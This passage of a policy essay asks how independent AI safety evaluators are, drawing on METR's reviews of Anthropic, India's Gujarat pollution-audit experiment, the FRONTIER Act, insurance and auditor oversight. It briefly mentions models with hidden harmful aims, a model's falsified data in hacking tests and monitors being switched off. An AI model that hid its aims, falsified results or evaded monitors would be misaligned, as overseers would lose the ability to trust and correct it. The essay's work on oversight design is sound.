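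Another explanation is that METR and the companies share mistaken assumptions. Both rely a good deal on the model's written reasoning, and METR measured the doubling with Anthropic's index and data. Barrett and colleagues, who had no such working relationship with DeepMind, raised the more basic objection that behavioural tests alone may never be enough to justify a high-stakes deployment. Outsiders might be expected to say this if insiders shared a blind spot, but Barrett and colleagues were also reviewing a different company by a stricter standard.

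METR may also have been reluctant to dissent. A reviewer who depends on a company for access can criticise its argument with fairly little risk, but rejecting its conclusion might end the relationship. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that a similar concern had influenced their drafting. However, two of METR's statements suggest that it was not determined to please. It wrote in May that the published evidence alone would probably not have convinced it, and in November it doubted Anthropic's position on a threshold in the company's own policy.

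The number of times METR has agreed can't show whether it is an excellent reviewer or one that never dissents, because both would have agreed every time if the risk was always low.

A better test would give the same private evidence to METR and to a reviewer who needs nothing from the company, and have both write down a probability of catastrophe before seeing the company's conclusion. If METR's figures were consistently lower, reluctance would be a likely reason. If the figures matched, both reviewers could still share a mistaken assumption. To test for that, organisers could include a model they had secretly trained to have harmful aims, much as Goldman and Katz sent flawed research plans to ethics boards. Because the organisers would know the model's aims, they could tell that a low risk rating was wrong.

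Real outcomes rarely test verdicts about catastrophe, but narrower claims are easier to check. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters. METR, which reviewed sabotage and automated research, wasn't looking for that kind of error.

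METR's estimate of the pace of progress may be the first major finding that later evidence can test. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at the rate METR found, their benchmark scores should rise about twice as much over the next year as in a typical year before October 2025. A smaller rise would count against METR's view that there was no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, but it would not prove METR wrong about October 2026, since progress could have slowed afterwards.

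## Changing who pays, appoints and checks the reviewers

METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, but the companies it reviews chose it and can end its access. The best evidence of what happens when companies lose that kind of control comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system whose rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own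 auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the required readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. Each of the others got a randomly assigned auditor, whom a central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

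| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Overstatement of compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat checks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Better auditors volunteering for the new system can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one.

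Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants account for much of that difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced closure or having their electricity cut off less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for those at over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where a bad result could bring a severe penalty, which is a reason to doubt that better reviews of AI companies would achieve much if nobody had to act on them.

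The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every reformed plant got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and some would probably fail alone. Auditors could accept a higher fee without taking better readings, and random checks would be less effective if plants could still reward a lenient auditor with more work. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But this compares one year with the next, so something else could have changed at the same time.

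The Gujarat reform is strong evidence that new incentives can reduce deliberate misreporting, but weaker evidence that they can reduce motivated reasoning. An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, whereas the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment leaned towards their client while trying to be accurate. AI evaluators do run their tests, so they have less fabrication to eliminate, and the same reform might help them less.

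### What a repeat check needs

A repeat check deters a false report only if it can expose one. Suppose an auditor gains *G* from a lenient report and loses *L* if someone exposes it. If *q* is the chance of a repeat check and *d* is the chance that the check reveals the leniency, honesty pays when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *G*

In Gujarat *q* was 0.2. If a second reading always exposed a false one, the penalty would have to exceed five times the gain to deter false readings. At the same *q*, if a second reviewer recognised leniency only one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed fifty times the gain.

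Some AI findings are as easy to recheck as a pollution reading. A second team that repeated the UK AI Security Institute's 499 simulated hacking runs on Astra should usually get within about four percentage points of the original 12% attack rate, so a recheck would cast doubt on an evaluator's report of 3%. Rare failures, such as Astra's falsified data, are harder to recheck because a second team could easily see none. A recheck also requires the same model version, tools and level of access, which the developer controls.

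A second evaluator can't check a judgement such as "this model probably has no hidden aims" by measurement. Honest reviewers often disagree, as the NeurIPS committees did, so a mismatch doesn't show that either was lenient. Paying evaluators for accuracy could backfire if accuracy is judged by agreement with a colleague. Each would do best by guessing what the other will say, and an evaluator with an unusual but correct worry would lose money by reporting it. It would be better to base bonuses on whether evaluators find flaws secretly planted in models.

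### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest is much easier than removing it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosure works. Students saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and estimated its value. They had advice from other students who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

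Advisers with an incentive for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an incentive for high estimates suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 if they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their own estimates rose from about $17 to about $18. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers exaggerated partly because they expected to be discounted and partly because disclosure made them feel freer to mislead people who had been warned.

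These advisers couldn't refuse the conflict and had no reputation to lose. Later experiments changed both conditions. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish a biased adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose their incentives, and those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one. A disclosure rule for AI evaluators therefore looks most useful when they can still avoid the conflict and somebody can penalise them for keeping it. A note at the end of a report disclosing that its writers have friends at the company meets neither condition.

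### When accountability helps

Kunda points out that people reason more carefully if they know from the start that they must justify themselves. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock's review of the research, concluded that the audience matters a great deal. Accountability works best when people don't know the audience's views, and when the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached a judgement than about which answer they gave.

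People tend to give the answer they know their audience wants, and if they have already committed to a position, they defend it. Accountability can also make some errors worse, for instance when people give weight to irrelevant information because ignoring it would be hard to justify.

When an evaluator reports to a developer's executives a week before a launch, it is fairly obvious what the executives want to hear. Publishing the report doesn't entirely solve this, since many close readers of AI safety reports also have known views, usually opposed to the executives'. A better audience might be a testing expert whom the evaluator can't identify in advance and who examines the method before seeing the conclusion.

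### Verifiers that developers choose

Most American proposals let developers choose their reviewers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces these proposals to the scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to check that companies meet them. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a similar scheme, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters argue that officials know less about these systems than the companies do and that fixed rules go out of date, while competing private verifiers can keep up.

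Competition can also reward leniency. If developers choose and pay the verifiers, as they typically would under these proposals, a verifier known for being strict may lose customers.

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would require large developers to get a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and payment couldn't depend on the result. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

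Some of the bill's terms are better than anything evaluators have now. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff, and would report at least every six months. Its reports would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit them first. The government could also order the developer to obtain an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. This is the bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat checks, but those checks were random and independent colleges made them. The bill doesn't require a different verifier to carry out the extra assessment.

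The rule on payment also leaves a gap, because a developer that can't pay more for a good result this year can still hire someone else next year. Auditors in Gujarat's old system invented readings even though it, too, had certificates, limits on repeat business and penalties for false reports.

A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy. This might make verifiers more cautious, or lead them to list every conceivable problem to protect themselves. But if only a disaster would expose a lenient verdict, and the chance of one were 1 in 1,000, the threat would deter leniency only if the licence were worth at least a thousand times what the verifier gained by being lenient. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which makes them easier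 to recruit but gives them less reason to be careful.

Verifiers would also have to make a value judgement. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer could legally choose a verifier who cares more about the benefits.

*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The records matter because a verifier who arrives after a release can check whether a monitor works now, but needs a log to find out whether staff switched it off earlier.

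### Insurers with their own money at risk

The Institute for Law & AI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. Unlike a verifier, an insurer can lose a great deal of money by underestimating a danger, so it has a reason to investigate, charge more for risky models and insist on precautions.

The usual objection is that insurers can't price rare catastrophes because they have no past claims to learn from. They would depend on the same expert estimates that differed about eightfold in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Developers would presumably also choose their insurer, and the insurer that most underestimates the risk can offer the lowest price.

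Even an insurer that knew the true risk would have too little reason to reduce it. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of damage and the policy covers $10 billion. Halving the risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 per year would save society $1 billion a year on average, but would save the insurer only $10 million. The insurer would rationally refuse to spend $20 million on an investigation that halved the risk, even though the investigation would be worth fifty times as much to society.

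When the US Congress made insurance compulsory for nuclear reactors in 1957, private insurers together offered only $60 million of cover per reactor, and the government had to promise up to $500 million more. Insurers seem wary of AI as well. Some have asked for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to settle these requests.

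The objection is less serious for smaller, more frequent harms. Break-ins by AI agents, leaked data and faulty code could soon produce enough claims for insurers to set prices, and an insurer doesn't need an exact price to require a working monitor. Insurance could give insurers a financial reason to check ordinary safeguards, some of which also protect against catastrophe, but it would do little about dangers that have no smaller version for insurers to learn from.

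### Pooled funding and random assignment

In the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform, all large developers, or taxpayers, would pay into a fund that a public body uses to hire evaluators. No developer could then reward or punish its own reviewer. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so a similar fee for evaluations wouldn't be a very new legal idea.

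Random assignment could help even with very few evaluators. In the earlier example, the most lenient of four evaluators caught about 59% of dangerous systems, while an evaluator picked at random would catch about 75% on average.

However, Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same measurements. An AI evaluator that specialises in biological weapons can't replace one that studies deception, so evaluators would have to be drawn at random within each specialty, where there may be only one or two candidates. A new evaluator would also need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it is expensive to get to know a client. That seems right for AI, although it also gives evaluators and company staff more time to become friends.

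Public funding also has a weakness, because a government that wants its country to lead in AI may not want strict reviews. A fund financed by a fixed levy and run by an independent board would be harder to cut than a yearly budget.

### An auditor of auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board can also set standards, investigate and impose fines. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI, which would use government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

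Under the accounting board, companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2023 the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected. The board doesn't inspect a purely random sample, and insufficient evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, two decades of inspections had not made careful auditing routine.

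Inspectors can also be compromised. In 2017 the accounting firm KPMG dismissed several partners after its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. A former board employee had brought some of that information with him when he joined the firm. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and the same rule would be sensible for moves between auditors and their inspector.

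| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What a lenient reviewer could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | Its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer, presumably | Developer, through premiums | Its own money, up to the policy limit |
| Pooled fund | Public body or random draw | All large developers, or taxpayers | Future assignments, if someone checks the work |
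| Auditor of auditors | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Its accreditation |

The Gujarat experiment suggests that these arrangements should be combined. Evaluators paid from a pooled fund have no reason to work hard unless somebody checks their work, and an inspector has a harder job if every evaluator's income depends on pleasing the developer.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. At the fourth level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

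In January 2026 they described level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

The levels would make it harder to pass off weak reviews as strong ones, though they don't change anyone's incentives directly. A company can currently announce that outsiders evaluated its model whether they had three days with the model or three months with the company's staff. If the level were published, readers would know which. Auditors should also state the conditions under which their findings hold, and Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new model, or a change to its monitors, could then end an approval without anyone having to admit a mistake.

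Some of the paper's dozens of contributors work at METR, Apollo, Transluce and a company that insures AI risks. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations could gain if governments made audits compulsory. To their credit, they want alternatives to payment by the audited company "urgently explored".

### State laws and the federal bill

States have moved faster than Congress, but they have mostly let developers keep choosing their reviewers. Institute for Law & AI reports that Connecticut's 2026 law creates a pilot program under which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. Illinois legislators passed a safety bill for advanced models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

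California's SB 813 would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Developers would then have a strong reason to seek a certificate and, if they could choose who issued it, to look for a lenient issuer. The Institute for Law & AI says the bill failed in the 2026 session, but Gizmodo reported in September that it had become law.

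The FRONTIER Act has not become law either. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on outside audits, risk transparency and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of that month.

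This change could matter for independence, because a state could then require random assignment or pooled funding even if Congress did not. But the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and may prefer to start again. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is already drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).
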